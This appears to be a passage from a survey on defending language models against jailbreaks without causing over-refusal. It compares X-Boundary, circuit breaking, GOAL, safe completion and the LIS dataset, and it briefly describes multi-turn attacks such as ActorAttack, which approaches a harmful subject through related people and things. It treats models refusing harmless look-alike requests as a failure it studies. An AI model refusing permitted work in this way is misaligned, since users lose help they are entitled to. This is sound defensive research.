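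The usual attack measure can also make a model look less safe when it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Tülu 3, an open model, has a public copy from each stage of its training, which included contrasting harmless examples. Between the first copy, trained by imitation, and the last, which followed DPO and reinforcement learning, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, and refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. The gap between the two rates grew from 20 to 46 points, even though the model looked slightly less safe on the usual measure. The gap for plain requests grew by about as much, from 55 to 80 points, so encoding reduced the gap by about 35 points both before and after the later training.

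### X-Boundary

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to sharpen the boundary directly. They argue that circuit breaking disrupts harmless representations close to harmful ones, such as the representation of a question about what methamphetamine does to the body. Their method keeps circuit breaking's two losses and adds a third.

As before, $h$ is an original representation and $h'$ is the one in the model being trained. The subscript $r$ marks a refusal of a harmful request, and $s$ marks a harmless request that is similar to a harmful one, together with a helpful answer. The separate loss is the average of

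$$\max\left(0,\ \cos(h'_r,h_s)\right).$$

The loss falls to zero once the refusal's representation is perpendicular to that of the similar harmless text. For example, if the refusal is at $(1,1)$ and the harmless text is at $(1,0)$, their cosine similarity is 0.71, and moving the refusal to $(0,1)$ reduces it to zero. The loss uses refusals because Lu and colleagues expect the rest of the training to move harmful answers towards refusals, so separating refusals from the harmless text should also separate harmful answers from it.

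The erase loss is circuit breaking's cosine term, and the retain loss now also covers the similar harmless text. The retain loss covers refusals too, so it holds them in place while the separate loss pushes them to move, and the balance depends on the weights. For Llama 3 8B, the separate and erase losses each go from a weight of 10 to 4 over the 180 steps, while the retain loss goes from 0 to 6.

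For Llama, the researchers took 500 similar harmless prompts from OR-Bench and had GPT-4o answer them. The harmful examples came from circuit breaking's training set and from ActorAttack conversations in a dataset by that attack's creators. ActorAttack is an automated attack that approaches a harmful subject through people and things connected with it.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B in percent. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates and the other four are refusal rates on harmless prompts. Every trained model used the ActorAttack data. In the circuit-breaking row with harmless data, training included the 500 OR-Bench prompts but not the separate loss.

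| Training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| Imitating refusals | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 42.3 | 22.0 | 57.3 |
| DPO | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 17.3 | 41.0 |
| Circuit breaking | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| Circuit breaking, harmless data | 15.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 35.3 |
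| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |

X-Boundary and circuit breaking stopped almost the same share of attacks, but X-Boundary refused far fewer harmless prompts. Explicit separation made the model more useful here without making it more robust. Simko and colleagues also found that a similar separation term added little protection to their triplet loss.

Even the gain in usefulness came mostly from the data. Adding the harmless prompts accounts for 63% to 87% of the drop in over-refusal from circuit breaking to X-Boundary, depending on the test, and the separate loss accounts for the rest. OR-Bench is an in-distribution test for models trained on the added prompts, which came from the same collection. The separate loss helped more on XSTest and OKTest, which people wrote by hand.

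Two other results, however, suggest that separation may help robustness when the harmless data or the type of model makes circuit breaking less effective. On Mistral 7B, adding the harmless prompts raised RedQueen's success rate from 11.5% to 30.0%, and the separate loss brought it back to 13.5%. On a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, circuit breaking reduced ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary reduced it to 34.0%. Different settings for circuit breaking might have helped as well.

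With X-Boundary, Llama's over-refusal rate still rose from 13.7% to 28.7% on PHTest, another automatically generated set. ActorAttack was also in-distribution, so RedQueen and Crescendo are better tests of unseen attacks. Every method in the table did well on those two, including simple imitation of refusals.

All four over-refusal tests use single prompts, while the attacks are conversations. A model could have learned to refuse whenever a conversation gradually approaches a sensitive subject, and none of these tests would detect it. Detecting it would require a test made of harmless conversations that approach such subjects in the same way.

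### GOAL

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* examines why a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, even when its training data labels them correctly. In Llama 2 7B Chat, these requests were visibly separate from harmful ones at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more with them in later layers. Refusals are repetitive, so the training gradients from harmful examples mostly point in a few shared directions, which is a possible cause.

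Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient from harmful examples. For a harmless look-alike, let $g$ be the gradient for giving the helpful answer and $g'$ the gradient for refusing. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes the look-alike's log-probability of refusal, relative to the helpful answer, by about

$$\eta\,(g'-g)\cdot\bar g.$$

If $\bar g$ aligns more closely with $g'$ than with $g$, this is positive, and learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse the look-alike.

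GOAL finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from each look-alike's gradient before each weight update. If the harmful gradients all pointed along the first coordinate, a look-alike gradient of $(3,4)$ would become $(0,4)$. GOAL leaves the harmful gradients unchanged, so they still affect how the model handles look-alikes. The case for this projection therefore rests mainly on the experiments. A contrastive loss also pushes harmful requests and look-alikes apart at the last layer and draws examples of the same kind together.

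GOAL trains on 500 examples, of which 100 are look-alikes from XSTest, PHTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench. OKTest is a fairer test because none of the training prompts came from it. The table gives the percentage of harmless OKTest prompts answered.

| Training | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7 | 92.3 | 94.0 |
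| Contrastive loss only | 82.0 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
| Gradient projection only | 85.3 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| GOAL | 87.3 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

On both Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning with similar data produced most of the improvement, just as the added harmless data did for X-Boundary. On Gemma, the choice of method mattered more. Safety scores on JailbreakBench rose from 90% to 97% for Gemma and stayed within one percentage point of their original values for the Llama models.

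However, the paper describes no jailbreak attack in its main experiments, which measure safety with JailbreakBench and four other sets of safety prompts. GOAL shows that training can sharpen the boundary between harmful requests and similar harmless ones in older small models, but it is still unknown whether the sharper boundary holds under an unseen attack.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

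X-Boundary and GOAL both try to separate harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. Safe completion, OpenAI's training method for GPT-5, instead judges the safety of the answer, so the model can give general information and leave out the operational details. If the reward is safety times helpfulness, a bare refusal might score $1\times0.2=0.2$, a safe partial answer $1\times0.7=0.7$, and a detailed recipe for harm $0\times1=0$, which would make refusing everything a poor strategy.

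Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. Reviewers found its response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, with the rest tied.

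In a separate automated evaluation, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were less severe. The prompts also came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, not from new jailbreaks or an adaptive attacker. The comparison is strong evidence that a model can be more helpful without becoming less safe in normal use, but little evidence about unseen attacks.

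Refusals in more recent models already seem to depend heavily on what an answer would provide. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time, whereas a boundary based only on topic would have blocked these too.

### Training on both sides of the boundary

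Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* that a model should learn from both jailbreaks, which are harmful prompts that look harmless, and harmless prompts that get refused because they look harmful. In their view, both require the model to look past the wording to the content. Their dataset, LIS, has 1,200 prompts from a collection of harmful requests that includes jailbreak tactics, and 1,200 harmless prompts that a safety classifier wrongly flags.

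They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. To test whether both halves of the training data mattered, they also trained it on 2,400 examples of only one kind. The table gives average rates, in percent, across several benchmarks.

| Training data | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1 | 56.5 |
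| Harmless prompts only | 27.4 | 18.1 |

Training on harmful prompts alone gave the best safety score, but the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Replacing half of the data with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones halved those refusals and added only 2.3 points to the unsafe rate. WildJailbreak's harmless imitations of harmful prompts had a similar effect with far more data.

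Li and colleagues report a better overall balance from LIS than from WildJailbreak's 262,000 examples, but the ranking depends on the test. The Llama model trained on LIS refused 10.5% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder benchmark, while the one trained on WildJailbreak refused 48.7%. On XSTest the order reversed, at 34.8% for LIS and 6.4% for WildJailbreak. The procedure for generating LIS's harmless prompts drew on FalseReject's, which may have given the LIS model an advantage on that benchmark. The jailbreak results don't establish resistance to unseen attacks either, because the training data included jailbreak tactics.

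### What a fair test reports

A fair test measures both the attack success rate and the refusal rate for harmless requests in the same disguise, such as a role-play, a translation or a long conversation. It should also measure the same rates for undisguised requests, because a 50% refusal rate is a small increase for a model that normally refuses 45% but a large one for a model that normally refuses 5%. The harmless requests should cover the same topics as the harmful ones and come from a different source than the training data.

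Most defences can be made stricter or more lenient, so a single pair of attack-success and over-refusal rates may reflect only the chosen setting. Lu and colleagues measured both rates every 100 training steps and plotted one against the other. As training went on, attacks succeeded less often and over-refusal rose. Such curves let readers compare methods' attack success at the same level of over-refusal, which is much more informative than comparing each method at its designers' preferred setting.

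Testers also need to record why an attack failed. The model may have refused, written nonsense or misunderstood the request. A separate classifier may also have blocked the exchange, and Jordan counted those blocks separately. Judges easily confuse these outcomes. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge model labelled 61% to 70% of responses to plain harmless requests as successful jailbreaks, and that another counted a response as a refusal when the model had only repeated the encoded text.

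Tests with adaptive attacks also need a harmless comparison. Once the attack has finished searching for prompts, testers can replace the harmful request in each final prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. If the defended model refuses those as well, its resistance may come from recognising the style of the attack, and an attacker who finds a different style may get through.
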